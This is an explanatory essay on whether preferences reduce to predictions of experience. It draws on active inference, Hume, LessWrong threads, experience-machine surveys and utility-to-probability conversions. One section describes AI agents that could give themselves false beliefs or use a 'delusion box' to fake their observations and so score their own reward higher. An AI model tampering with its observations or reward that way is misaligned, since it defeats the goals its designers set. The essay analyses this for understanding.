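# Can preferences be reduced to predictions of experience, and does the is-ought distinction stand in the way?

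## What would it mean to reduce a preference to a prediction?

A preference ranks one thing above another, such as tea above coffee. A prediction is an estimate of what will happen. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have mostly treated the two as different, and most theories of action need both, because a person who acts on purpose has to care how things turn out and have some idea of what her actions will bring about. Since the late 2000s, a number of neuroscientists and philosophers have tried to explain action with predictions alone. On their view, the brain predicts its own sensory input, and a goal is one of those predictions, held so firmly that the body moves to make it come true. Critics reply that this leaves out wanting. Some of the disagreement is about evidence from brains, but much of it is about what the proposal means, because "preferences are really predictions" can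 be read in at least four ways, some much easier to defend than others.

### One cold person, described twice

A woman sits in a cold flat at night. She wants to be warm, so she gets up and switches on the heater.

The traditional description of preference starts from a ranking. A woman prefers being warm to being cold and believes that her heater probably works, and together these explain why she gets up to turn it on. The entry *Preferences* (2006) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats preferences as an agent's comparative evaluations and contrasts them with matters of fact. A preference ordering extends such comparisons to a whole set of options or outcomes, including ones the agent will never encounter. The woman may rank a night in a desert above a night in an igloo, for example, without ever seeing either. Theorists usually assume that the ordering is complete (for any two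 items, she prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C), though real people's preferences often violate both assumptions.

A utility function assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes. When outcomes are uncertain, the relevant figure is expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Suppose being warm without getting up has a utility of 10 for her, being cold without getting up has a utility of 0, and getting up subtracts 2 whether she ends up warm or cold. The heater works nine times in ten, and she has a one in five chance of warming up if she stays under her blanket.

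Get up: 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−2) = 7
Stay put: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2

So she gets up. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out the standard method for assigning such numbers, which is due to the mathematician John von Neumann. We set cold at 0 and warm at 1, then offer her a choice between a tepid room for certain and a lottery between warm and cold. If she is indifferent when the lottery gives a one in five chance of warmth, the tepid room has utility 1/5. Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that this method works exactly when her preferences are complete and transitive and meet three further conditions on lotteries. The resulting function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, which is also the only difference between Celsius and Fahrenheit. If we double every utility in the calculation above and add 30, getting up still wins, by 44 to 34.

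The second description uses a prediction in place of a ranking. The woman's brain predicts warmth, her skin senses cold, and the mismatch is a prediction error. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) explains that a predictive brain can remove an error by revising the prediction to match the world or by changing the world to match the prediction. This is part of a general theory called active inference, on which perception and action both bring observations and a predictive model into agreement. Here the prediction of warmth stays fixed, so the error goes away only when she moves. *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024) discusses such "optimistic" or "stubborn" predictions, including the prediction of a body temperature of around 37°C. In the theory, this firmness is called precision, meaning the weight a prediction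 carries against incoming evidence. Yon and colleagues describe a hungry rat in the same terms. On this account, it presses a lever because it expects itself to press, since it expects not to be hungry later.

In both descriptions, she has a world model, an internal representation of how things are and how they would respond to her actions (the heater is by the door, and it will warm the room within ten minutes). Both can also express her uncertainty as a probability distribution, which spreads a total probability of 1 over the possibilities. If she stays put, her prediction distribution might give 0.8 to feeling cold and 0.2 to feeling warm. These are probabilities of anticipated experience, meaning what she expects to perceive or feel. They can differ from the probabilities that the room will be cold or warm, since someone with a fever can feel cold in a warm room.

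### Two lists, and two theses of Hume's

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may match word for word and differ only in how each man uses his. If a list and the basket disagree, as Thompson (1998) puts it in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*, the shopper corrects the mismatch by changing the basket and the detective by changing his list. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief is like the detective's list because it should change to match the world, while a desire is like the shopper's because the world should change to match it.

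Philosophers still disagree about how to state literally the different ways that beliefs and desires fit the world. *Desire* (2009), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes two proposals. On the first, beliefs ought to conform to the world, while the world ought to conform to desires. On the second, the world tends to cause beliefs that fit it, while desires tend to cause a world that fits them. The choice matters for reducing preferences to predictions because the causal version mentions only what tends to cause what, which a predictive theory might be able to explain. The version with "ought" includes a norm in the definition of desire, so a theory made of facts about prediction would have to explain that norm too.

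Direction of fit is a modern way to develop an idea of David Hume's. Hume held that a desire lacks "any representative quality". Sobel and Copp's *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (2001) quotes this phrase and reads it as a contrast with beliefs, which copy the world when they are true. In the present-day Humean view, as Junker and colleagues state it, explaining an action that someone takes as a means to an end requires both a belief and a desire, desires do not reduce to beliefs, and only desires have motivational force. The International Encyclopedia of Ethics' *Direction of Fit* (2013) reports that some philosophers have tried to use direction of fit to support this last claim, and to conclude that even a belief about what is right cannot move anyone by itself. The heater example gives the idea some intuitive support, because a woman who liked the cold could hold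 exactly the same beliefs about the heater and leave it off.

Hume is also the usual source for the is-ought gap, the thesis that no statement of what ought to be follows from statements of what is alone. From "she is cold" and "the heater would warm her" it does not follow that she ought to switch it on, unless some premise about what is good or worth doing comes in too. (Scholars disagree about what Hume himself meant by the passage.)

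The Humean picture of motivation is a claim about what causes people to act, whereas the is-ought gap concerns which conclusions follow from which premises. The two are easy to confuse because both come from Hume and both set something apart from plain fact. A neuroscientist might one day show that a single kind of brain state functions as both belief and desire. That would count against the Humean picture, but the inference from "is" to "ought" would remain as doubtful as before.

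### Four claims

The content claim is that preferences are about the agent's own future experience and not about the world. On this view, the woman cares about the temperature of the flat only as a means to feeling warm. *Born to act* (Krupnik 2025), which defends active inference as a theory of motivation, supports a version of this claim by arguing that the brain has no direct access to the outside world, so "its only object of desire is its internal goal states". *The Domain of Your Utility Function* (de Blanc 2009) sets out a similar argument in order to reject it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on desire, most theories take desires to aim at states of affairs, such as that one drinks some tea. This is compatible with the content claim, since feeling warm is also a state of affairs, but it gives no reason to think that people care only about feelings.

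The format claim concerns notation. The woman's preference can be written as a probability distribution over experiences, called her preference distribution, with, say, 0.95 on feeling warm and 0.05 on feeling cold. *A formal model of interpersonal inference* (2014) builds such distributions by converting the payoffs of outcomes into probabilities, so that outcomes with higher payoffs get more weight. The paper calls the results "prior beliefs" and adds that such beliefs are not motivationally neutral, which suggests that "belief" has a special meaning here.

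The identity claim is that wanting is the same kind of state as expecting. The philosopher Andy Clark endorses something close to it in *Beyond desire?* (2019), where he defends a predictive theory in which desires emerge as webs of prior beliefs and a single construct plays the roles of both belief and desire. Clark and two co-authors wrote more bluntly, as quoted by Yon and colleagues, that "there is no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions". Krupnik also calls the dichotomy unnecessary.

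Finally, the normative claim is that facts about an agent's predictions settle what she ought to do. Wording in the active inference literature sometimes leans this way. *A World unto Itself* (2019), a paper on human communication, loosely calls organisms "normative models", meaning that each one models how things ought to be for a creature of its kind. A review of the textbook *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes a passage in which a good fit between model and world has a "prescriptive" side, in that the organism realizes the sensations it prefers. Both passages use ethical vocabulary to describe the fact that organisms act to bring certain sensations about. Whether they ought to is a separate question, and neither passage gives an argument about it.

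### Accepting one and denying another

If the woman moves to a mountain cabin with no heater, by midnight she knows that she will be cold until morning. Her prediction distribution now puts 0.98 on cold, while her preference distribution still puts 0.95 on warmth. Junker and colleagues give a similar example of an imaginary agent that prefers seeing red but lives in entirely blue surroundings. It learns to expect blue and still prefers red. Its expectation and its preference are both probability distributions, but they respond to different evidence and have different functions, so Junker and colleagues conclude that the agent has beliefs and desires in Hume's sense. They also point out that in Bayesian statistics a "belief" is only a probability distribution over a set of states, and the term does not imply that the distribution ought to match the world.

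One can accept that preferences can be written in the same format as predictions while denying that they are predictions. *Active Inference* (2026), a paper on how to characterise agency in AI systems, takes this position. It treats an agent's beliefs as its updated estimates of hidden states and model parameters, and its desires as prior preferences over observations, so the mathematics keeps the Humean distinction between belief and desire.

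The notation also doesn't require the content claim. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) allows preferences over either the observations an agent would like to sense or the states it would like to be in. The format claim, as stated, concerns experience, but the same notation works for anything with a list of possibilities. The woman could assign 0.99 to her parents' pipes surviving the frost, whether or not she ever hears about them.

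One can also accept the content claim without the identity claim. A psychological hedonist thinks that people want nothing for its own sake except pleasure, and may also agree with Hume that wanting pleasure is quite different from expecting it. The reverse combination is less familiar but also coherent. Someone could hold that wanting a child's bedroom to be warm just is stubbornly predicting that it is warm, and this prediction is about the bedroom and need not be about anything the parent will feel.

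To consider the normative claim, suppose the woman has a fever. She shivers, feels cold and piles on blankets. A predictive theorist might say that her brain now predicts a body temperature of 39°C and that she acts to make the prediction true. Even if this is right, and her wanting the blankets is nothing more than this prediction operating in her brain, whether she ought to pile them on is still a medical question.

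With some added assumptions, however, the identity claim implies others. If every prediction is a probability distribution, it implies a version of the format claim. If every prediction is also a prediction of sensory input, it implies the content claim too. Predictive theories of the brain tend to make both assumptions, which probably explains why their defenders and critics so often treat the claims as a package. The reverse implications don't hold, since someone can write a want as a distribution without accepting that wanting is expecting. The normative claim doesn't follow from the other three, alone or together, without a further premise that already contains an "ought", such as that people ought to do whatever satisfies their preferences.

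### Saying what a thing is and writing it differently

To reduce one thing to another is to say what it consists in, while to represent it is only to describe it in some notation. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a pencil that is 19 centimetres long, or 7.48 inches. Converting between the units doesn't explain what length is. It also works equally well in both directions, so it can't show that centimetres are more fundamental than inches. Similarly, being able to convert utilities into probabilities and back gives no reason to think that predictions are basic and preferences are derived from them.

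The textbook also points out that utilities and probabilities stand for non-numerical facts about an agent, not numbers written in the agent's head. A theorist has to say which facts. In von Neumann's method, they are facts about which lotteries the woman would choose. A theorist who replaces her utilities with a preference distribution must still say what about her makes 0.95 the right figure for warmth. If the answer is again her choices between lotteries, the new notation has not eliminated preferences from the account.

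In economics, the direction of the reduction changed while the formula stayed the same. Economists once explained preferences by pleasure, as the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on preferences recounts. On that view, a person prefers X to Y if and only if X yields her more utility, where utility means a quantity of pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure the quantity. His successors treated preference as basic and constructed the utility function to reflect it. "X is preferred to Y if and only if X has more utility" is true on both views, so a reader can't tell from the formula alone whether its author explains preference by utility or utility by preference.

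A reduction therefore has to say more, which means that counterexamples can refute it. Theories of desire can serve as models. The most widely held theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia's survey is that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. A rival theory replaces the disposition to act with a disposition to feel pleasure when the thing seems to be so, and the philosopher Timothy Schroeder identifies desires with mechanisms of reward-based learning. A simpler version of the action theory, in which desiring something is just being disposed to act so as to bring it about, needs repair because it implies that a woman with a tendency to stutter desires to stutter.

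A predictive reduction would have the same form: to desire something is to predict it so firmly that one acts to make it true instead of revising the prediction. Without the firmness condition, the theory would imply that the woman in the cabin desires the cold night she confidently expects. Dennis Stampe, a critic of theories that tie desire to action, described a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and who becomes disposed to serve that way because he believes it, though he does not want to double-fault. Stampe raised the case against a different theory, but an expectation of failure that helps to produce the failure looks at least as troublesome for a predictive one, even with the firmness condition. A defender might answer that the player's expectation is the wrong sort, because he would drop it after a few good serves, whereas the woman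 keeps predicting warmth through a whole night of evidence against it. That may well be right, but the defender then has to explain what makes some predictions resist evidence in the way that goals do, without mentioning what the player wants.

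## Do people prefer states of the world or only their own experiences?

A theory that builds goals out of predicted sensations would be easier to defend if people wanted only sensations. The woman in the cold flat mostly wants to feel warm, which fits the theory well. Her wish that her parents' pipes survive the frost is harder to fit, though according to the content claim, even that wish is about an experience she expects to have.

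In 2009 the claim set off a long argument on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and decision theory. The thread, *Post your utility function*, began with a different problem. Its author had listed some things worth wanting and tried to give each a number of points. For many pairs, the author would not have traded either item for the other, and two months later the numbers looked completely wrong. One commenter asked what a utility function should assign numbers to. States of the universe at a moment won't do, because someone may value bringing up a child and not just the child's existence. Whole histories of the universe looked more promising. Another commenter replied that the numbers have to be assigned to things in "the map, not the territory", meaning a person's model of the world rather than the world itself. Much of the later discussion was about whether preferences can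 be about the territory at all.

### The argument for experience alone

Peter de Blanc argued for the content claim in a follow-up post, *The Domain of Your Utility Function*. His argument has roughly the following steps.

1. What a person chooses depends on the outside world only through her present state of mind.
2. So the input to her utility function must be a state of mind and not a state of the world.
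3. So when she compares outcomes, she can compare only the experiences she expects to have in them.

The first step in the argument, which is hard to deny, is that if two situations leave a person in exactly the same state of mind, she makes the same choice in both, however different the situations are. A commenter in the original thread imagined that all pigs acquire humanlike thoughts and emotions overnight. His views on pig farming would stay the same until he heard the news.

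De Blanc thinks the argument goes wrong later, because "state of mind" changes meaning between the second step and the third. It first refers to the mind doing the calculation now, and then to the mind the person expects to have afterwards. In his diagrams, the present mind is a big box that contains the imagined futures, and each future contains a tiny box for the mind the person would have there. Everything that goes into the calculation comes from inside the big box, but it needn't come from the tiny ones.

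To put the same point in symbols, let w be a possible future, p(w | a) its probability if she performs act a, and e(w) what she would experience in it.

Any feature of the future may count: EU(a) = Σ p(w | a) × u(w)
Only experience counts: EU(a) = Σ p(w | a) × v(e(w))

The second formula is a special case of the first, in which two futures that feel the same to her must have the same utility. Every number in both formulas comes from her present mind, so they are compatible with the first step of the argument. Both also satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Decision theory therefore allows people to care only about their own experiences, but it doesn't require them to.

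A comment under de Blanc's post describes a case in which the formulas disagree. A man's best friend is dying, and there are two pills. If the friend swallows the first, he recovers but gives off a pheromone that convinces the man for life that he died. If the man swallows the second, his friend dies, but the man believes for life that his friend recovered and went to live on another planet, and he sometimes hallucinates pleasant conversations with him. Suppose the friend's survival is worth 10 to the man and the pleasant belief is worth 3. The man's predictions are the same in both calculations, but the first formula scores the pills 10 and 3. The second leaves out the friend's survival and scores them 0 and 3, so by that formula the man lets his friend die.

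Another commenter objected that an agent has access only to sense data. It must reconstruct states of the world from what it perceives, so any utility function over those states that it can compute is really a function of sense data. This is partly right. A complete record would cover everything the man will ever do and perceive, including the moment when he hands over the pill. We can give each possible record the average utility of the worlds in which it could occur, weighted by how probable each world is given the record. If he maximises the expected value of these numbers, he makes the same choices as before, so a preference over worlds can be rewritten as a preference over records of experience. But each record's number depends on what the record is evidence of, not on how it feels to live through. The record that starts with the first pill scores well because the friend is probably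 alive, even though the years that follow are sad. The conversion can't show which of the two preferences is more basic.

### The sister on Mars

The thread's main test case involves Omega, an imaginary, enormously powerful being who appears in many decision puzzles. Omega gives a man two options. In the first, his sister is alive and well on Mars, but they can never contact each other again. In the second, Omega kills her, and a chatbot that feels nothing impersonates her in happy weekly chats with him. Whichever he picks, Omega erases his memory of the choice. The commenter who proposed the case said he would choose Mars without hesitation.

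The erasure is there to keep guilt and pride out of the futures he is comparing. Afterwards he will have either cheerful chats or silence, and the chats are better to live through. If he could compare only anticipated experiences, he should choose the chatbot.

The thread's most persistent defender of the content claim replied that the immediate pain of thinking about killing the sister outweighs the milder but longer pain of losing touch with her. On his account, the chooser evaluates his own reaction to an imagined story. He added that choosing Mars lets the man see himself as an altruist, and that someone who really cared about his sister would have asked whether she would rather die than be stuck there. The proposer answered this last objection by putting the man on Mars and leaving his sister on Earth. The defender replied that the choice would still be about the man's experience in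 the moments before Omega erased his memory.

De Blanc's version of the argument concerned anticipated experiences, but in this reply a present experience supposedly decides the matter. On his version, a person who would die for others must expect enough satisfaction in her last moments to outweigh the rest of her life. De Blanc thought this psychologically unrealistic, though he admitted he had no good reference for his guess about how brains add up joy. Appealing to present distress avoids that difficulty but doesn't explain why one thought hurts so much more than the other. The obvious explanation is that in one of them the sister is dead. The proposer said that his reaction is his evaluation of an imagined future world. If so, the distress is part of his preferring that she live and can't be a rival explanation of his choice.

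To try to separate the two, suppose Omega offers a drug that removes all distress for the minute it takes to choose the chatbot. A man who wanted only to escape his distress would have no reason to refuse it. The defender could reply that the thought of taking the drug is distressing too, and say the same about every further variation, but then no choice would count against his view.

The proposer said that his model of the future contains both how he expects the world to be and how he expects to think it is. The two normally agree, but when they differ, as in the chatbot case, his feelings respond more strongly to how he expects the world to be.

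He also gave an evolutionary reason to expect feelings like this. Suppose one version of a gene makes people want both to help their relatives and to appear helpful, while another makes them want only to appear helpful, to themselves as well as to others. People with the second version look for the easiest way to appear helpful, so they help too little, and fewer of the relatives who carry the same gene survive. Selection should likewise favour feelings that follow a person's model of the future world over feelings that follow her model of her own future mind, because only the first kind reliably leads to decisions that help. The defender objected that he had not been talking about signalling, and that a creature shaped by kin selection still only keeps its inner readings within a certain range, as a thermostat does.

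The strength of the evolutionary argument depends on how often our ancestors could get the feeling without the fact. A parent who wanted only to stop hearing a baby cry could feed it or walk out of earshot, and the parents who walked away would have left fewer descendants. But in much of family life, the easiest way to feel that one's relatives are well is for them to be well, so selection would have only slightly favored wanting their welfare over wanting the feeling. The argument therefore makes it likely that some preferences are about the world, but it doesn't show how many.

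### What a mind computes and what it is about

The dispute rests on the inference that because a mind computes its preferences from its own model of the world, its preferences are about that model. A participant in the thread tested this by asking whether human knowledge, too, is only about our models. An astronomer's belief that Mars has two moons is a state of her brain, which she reached through images and calculations, but it is still a belief about Mars, and the moons make it true. Another commenter pointed out that a person's head can contain a description of how that head travels around the sun. Being computed in a mind doesn't prevent a belief from being about Mars, so it can't by itself prevent a preference from being about a sister who lives there.

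The defender thought that knowledge can exist in mechanical form with no human present, whereas "preference" is a label that observers attach to behaviour. This may be a good reason to doubt that anyone has preferences, but it is no reason to think that the preferences people have are about experience. He also held that one thing is about another only to a third party who sees a resemblance between them. On that view, neither beliefs nor preferences are about anything in themselves, which leaves the content claim without a subject, since it is a claim about what preferences are about.

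The inference causes a second problem for the people who rely on it. If people couldn't prefer anything beyond their present mental model, they couldn't prefer future pleasures either. Tonight the woman has only a model of tomorrow morning's warmth, just as she has only a model of Mars. One commenter made the related point that people who care only about their maps still care about part of the territory, because their maps are physical things in the world.

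Still, preferences are not quite like knowledge. If the astronomer thinks that Mars has three moons, a telescope will count against her. Nothing similar happens to the man who wants his sister alive when she is dead, because his preference isn't a mistake. So it is harder to settle what a preference is about than what a belief is about, and the best evidence is probably what people do when the world and their experience of it come apart. The thread has an everyday example. A married commenter would rather have his wife cheat and find out about it than have her cheat and go on trusting her. He noted that this ranking has a practical consequence, which is that if he were unsure, he would look for more information. Someone who wanted only a comfortable belief would often do better not to look. (Doubt is unpleasant too, and some people investigate just to be rid of it, so the test is far from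 perfect.)

### Agents that can fool themselves

The two kinds of goal are easier to tell apart in an artificial agent, where a programmer can write down exactly what it maximises. JGWeissman (2010), in *Maximise Expected Utility, not Expected Perception of Utility*, imagines an agent whose designers want it to optimise a utility function U over states of the universe. They give it a procedure, CalculateUtility, that calculates U from the agent's current knowledge, and program it to choose the action with the highest expected result when it runs the procedure. This can differ from maximising U, because the agent may have the chance to give itself a false belief.

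Suppose, with invented numbers, that option A leaves the agent convinced that the universe is in a state worth 100 when the true state is worth 0. Option B brings about a state worth 60, and the agent will know it.

Expected result of running CalculateUtility afterwards: A = 100, B = 60
Expected value of U: A = 0, B = 60

The agent as programmed picks A. This is not a mistake, since it correctly predicts that A will lead it to compute 100. For the agent to pick B, its designers must have it apply U now to the states it predicts, instead of predicting what it will later compute. This is de Blanc's distinction between the big box and the tiny ones, and here it changes what the agent does even though its knowledge and U are the same under both designs.

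In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau coined the term "delusion box" for a device that lets an agent alter its own observations. If an agent's goal is defined over observations, a faked reading of 100 is worth as much to it as an accurate one, so it will use the box whenever faking is easier. An agent whose goal is defined over the world has no reason to fake the reading, because doing so leaves the world as it was. It might even avoid the box, since it needs accurate observations to achieve its goal.

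A commenter under JGWeissman's post argued that utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is by definition what an agent maximises in expectation, and that it applies to options, not perceived outcomes. That is correct, but it doesn't settle which options people prefer, since someone could prefer the delusion box and still satisfy every condition of the theorem.

### The experience machine

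The best-known attempt to find out what people do prefer is the philosopher Robert Nozick's "experience machine", from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The machine gives people whatever experiences they like, and Nozick asked whether they would plug in. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* says that people plug in for two years at a time in his 1974 version and for life in a version from 1989. Users of the later machine don't remember entering it, so their pleasures aren't spoiled by knowing they are artificial. They can also have some uncertainty programmed in.

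Nozick expected people to refuse the experience machine, and he took this as a sign that they want contact with reality as well as pleasant experiences. His main target was hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself. But hedonism is a view about what is good for people, and someone might refuse the machine and be worse off for it. A refusal is more direct evidence about what people want, provided they refuse for the reason Nozick had in mind.

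Most people do refuse to plug in. In 2012 the philosopher Dan Weijers gave first-year students one experience machine scenario each. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* reports that 16 percent of the 79 who got Nozick's original version said they would plug in. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 9 percent of those unwilling to plug in, perhaps six students, gave reasons like "getting out every two years would be depressing". They were worrying about how they would feel, so their refusals fit the content claim.

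Felipe De Brigard reversed the question in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man comes to your door and explains that your brain has been plugged into an experience machine by mistake, and that your whole life so far has been a computer program. He asks whether you would like to be unplugged. De Brigard put this to 72 American undergraduates. He told some of them nothing about their real lives, told others that they were really in a maximum security prison, and told the rest that they were multimillionaire artists living in Monaco.

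| Survey | Current life | Share choosing reality |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers, Nozick's original offer | Real | 84% |
| De Brigard, nothing said about the real life | Simulated | 54% |
| De Brigard, prisoner | Simulated | 13% |
| De Brigard, rich artist in Monaco | Simulated | 50% |

De Brigard attributes this to status quo bias, a tendency to prefer whatever one already has. The LessWrong poster who would swap neither X for Y nor Y for X may have the same bias. De Brigard's best evidence is the Monaco group, whose members could have had both reality and luxury, yet half of them chose to stay where they were. But the numbers are small. If the groups were equal in size, each had 24 people, and the difference between 54 percent and 50 percent is one student.

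Status quo bias could explain a good part of the fall from 84 percent to about half. If it were the only cause, most of the students who heard nothing about their real lives should have stayed in the machine, but roughly half wanted to leave. Some of them may have wanted contact with reality, and others may have been curious. More importantly, the bias doesn't support the content claim. It offers another explanation for the refusals, which makes them weaker evidence that people value reality, but it doesn't show that people value only experience. The Monaco group is also a problem for the content claim. A student who cared only about the quality of her future experiences would have had good reason to leave, unless she doubted that she would enjoy being a rich artist. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, now appeals to risk aversion as well as status quo bias, and risk aversion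 might account for some of those doubts.

The philosopher Basil Smith suggested in 2011 that people fear losing specific things, such as their relationships and the place where they live. A student who unplugs from the machine loses everyone she has ever known. Nozick's original description doesn't make clear whether people can keep experiencing their existing relationships inside the machine, so they may refuse to plug in because they don't want to lose particular friends, rather than because they value reality in general. Smith also doubted that any survey could work, because he thought people filling in a form can't put themselves in the state of mind of someone who faces such a choice. Weijers has argued against this at length.

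To reduce the bias, Weijers wrote a scenario about a stranger named Boris, who has spent half his life in the machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Most of his best experiences happened in the machine, and he must now choose one or the other for good. Of the 82 students who read the scenario, 54.5 percent said Boris should choose the machine, far more than the earlier 16 percent, according to *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*. But Weijers also changed the question, since these students were advising someone else. Some people who reject the machine for themselves would still advise a stranger to enter it, perhaps because they give happiness more weight in a stranger's life than in their own. And a student who hopes Boris will be happy in the machine has a preference about something she will never experience.

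Some of the reluctance to enter Nozick's experience machine may be about the machinery. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, compared the machine with two less disruptive options, a pill that provides pleasant experiences and a pill that improves overall functioning. People accepted the pills more readily than the machine. The experience pill involves no tank or wires, so its greater popularity suggests that some of the people who refuse the machine are objecting to those. The result for the functioning pill is harder to interpret, because someone who functions better may both feel better and get more done.

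The case of the dying friend avoids several of these problems. Neither pill preserves the man's present life, so status quo bias doesn't favour either one. With either pill, he stays in the real world and ends up with a false belief about his friend, but the second gives him a more pleasant future. If he picks the first, it is hard to see what he could be choosing except his friend's survival. The commenter who devised the case only presumed that readers would pick the first pill, and readers give up nothing by saying they would. But the content claim is about everyone's preferences, so a single person who sincerely made that choice would refute it.

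## Can a utility function be rewritten as a probability distribution?

Preferences can perhaps be written as probabilities, whatever they are about. The preference distribution of the woman in the cold flat put 0.95 on feeling warm and 0.05 on feeling cold, but those numbers were only an illustration. The format claim needs a rule that converts utilities into probabilities and back, so that anyone who has the distribution can work out what the agent prefers. The usual rule uses the exponential function, and a less familiar one multiplies each utility by a probability.

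### From utilities to probabilities

Let U(o) be the utility of an outcome o. The exponential rule gives that outcome the probability

p(o) = exp(U(o)/T) / Z

where T is any positive number and Z is the sum of exp(U(o)/T) over all the outcomes. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a man gives tea a utility of 2, coffee 1 and hot water 0, and T is 1. The exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107, so p is 0.665 for tea, 0.245 for coffee and 0.090 for hot water.

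Taking natural logarithms of both sides takes us back again:

ln p(o) = U(o)/T − ln Z

T and Z are the same for every outcome, so ln p is the man's utility function with a different zero and a different unit. If he picks the act with the highest expected ln p, he makes the same choices as if he maximised expected utility.

T is called the temperature because physicists use the same formula for the probabilities of a system's states at a given temperature. An outcome with one more unit of utility than another is exp(1/T) times as probable, which is 2.7 times when T is 1 and 7.4 times when T is a half. The man's choices between lotteries don't determine T, so many distributions describe the same preferences. The woman's utilities of 10 for warm and 0 for cold give warm a probability of 0.95 if T is about 3.4, but 0.993 if T is 2, so the figure of 0.95 doesn't measure how much she likes warmth.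 The relative spacing of the logarithms of the probabilities is the same at every temperature. If a tepid room is a fifth of the way from cold to warm in utility, ln p for the tepid room is a fifth of the way from ln p for cold to ln p for warm.

*A conversion between utility and information* (Ortega and Braun, 2009) derives the logarithm from three requirements on rewards. Rewards must be real numbers, they must add up, and more probable events must have higher rewards. Adding up means, for example, that the reward of coffee and a croissant is the reward of the coffee plus the reward of the croissant given that one has had the coffee. The probability of two events together is a product, while their reward is a sum, and the logarithm is the only order-preserving function that turns products into sums.

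The third requirement assumes that probability and desirability go together, which a skeptic of the reduction would deny. One of the paper's examples is a biased coin treated as an agent. The coin lands heads nine times in ten, so heads has a reward of ln 0.9, or −0.11, and tails has a reward of ln 0.1, or −2.30. Few people would conclude that the coin wants to land heads. If a formula connects probability with desirability, the theorem identifies it, but the theorem gives no reason to think that whatever is probable is desired.

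### Forbidden outcomes and infinite sets

The exponential function is never zero, so the rule never gives an outcome a probability of exactly 0. Someone who writes down a preference distribution directly might want to use 0, as the woman might for her parents dying in a house fire. But the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so any act with the slightest chance of that outcome would have an expected utility of minus infinity. If switching the heater on and leaving it off both carry some risk, they come out equally bad, and the calculation can't help her choose.

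A utility of minus infinity also violates Continuity, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that Continuity implies a person would accept a small enough chance of any outcome, however bad, in return for a likely slight improvement. Many people say they wouldn't risk their lives for $10, but they would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. A preference distribution can represent such people by giving death a very small probability. With T at 1, a probability of one in a million puts an outcome a finite 13.8 units of utility below a near-certain one.

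The conversion can also fail when there are infinitely many outcomes. Suppose someone will receive a ticket with a whole number on it and doesn't care which number it is, so every number has a utility of 0. Each number then adds exp(0) = 1 to Z, which becomes infinite, and no probability distribution gives infinitely many numbers the same probability. Z is also infinite whenever infinitely many outcomes have utilities above some fixed number. Ortega and Braun state their conversion for any countable set of outcomes whose desirabilities have an upper limit, but it also requires Z to be finite. Z is finite if the utilities fall fast enough, as when the ticket numbered n has a utility of −n.

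The standard theory also has trouble with infinite sets, but in different cases. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, considers an agent that is uncertain which of infinitely many computable environments it is in. Under his assumptions, one of which he suggests may be implausible, an unbounded utility function makes the expected utility of every policy undefined. The woman with the ticket has a bounded utility function and her expected utility is always 0, so only the exponential form fails for her.

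One remedy is to start with another distribution p₀ over the tickets and multiply each p₀(o) by exp(U(o)/T). The total is then finite as long as the utilities have an upper limit. But an outcome can then have a high probability either because the woman likes it or because p₀ was already high, so nobody can recover her utilities without knowing p₀.

### Matching and maximising

A preference distribution looks like a target for the actual probabilities of outcomes. If the man's distribution puts 0.665 on tea, perhaps he wants to get tea with probability 0.665. This reading changes the theory, because until now he used p only to score individual outcomes.

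To see how, we need a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Let r(o) be the probability of outcome o if he performs some act. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of r from p is

D(r‖p) = Σ r(o) × ln(r(o)/p(o))

The KL divergence of r from p is 0 if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping r and p usually changes its value, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is infinite if r gives a positive probability to an outcome that has probability 0 in p.

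Suppose the man can use either of two vending machines. One always dispenses tea. The other dispenses tea, coffee or hot water at random, with the probabilities in p.

| Machine | Expected utility | Entropy | Divergence from p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always tea | 2 | 0 | 0.408 |
| Random | 1.575 | 0.832 | 0 |

If he maximises expected utility, he uses the machine that always dispenses tea. If he tries to match p, he uses the random one, although tea is his favourite drink. The entropy column explains the difference. Entropy, H(r) = −Σ r(o) × ln r(o), measures how unpredictable a distribution is, and it is 0 when the outcome is certain. Substituting U(o)/T − ln Z for ln p(o) in the definition of divergence gives

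T × D(r‖p) = T × ln Z − [expected utility + T × H(r)]

T × ln Z is the same for both machines, so the man minimises the divergence by maximising the quantity in square brackets. The random machine lowers his expected utility by 0.425 but raises the entropy by 0.832. Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, call the bracketed quantity "free utility" and show that the exponential distribution maximises it.

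The woman's preference distribution puts 0.95 on being warm. Her heater works nine times in ten, so switching it on has a divergence of 0.021 from it. A new heater that never fails would have a divergence of 0.051. If she wanted to match her preference distribution, she would, oddly, refuse the new heater, and her ideal heater would leave her cold one night in twenty.

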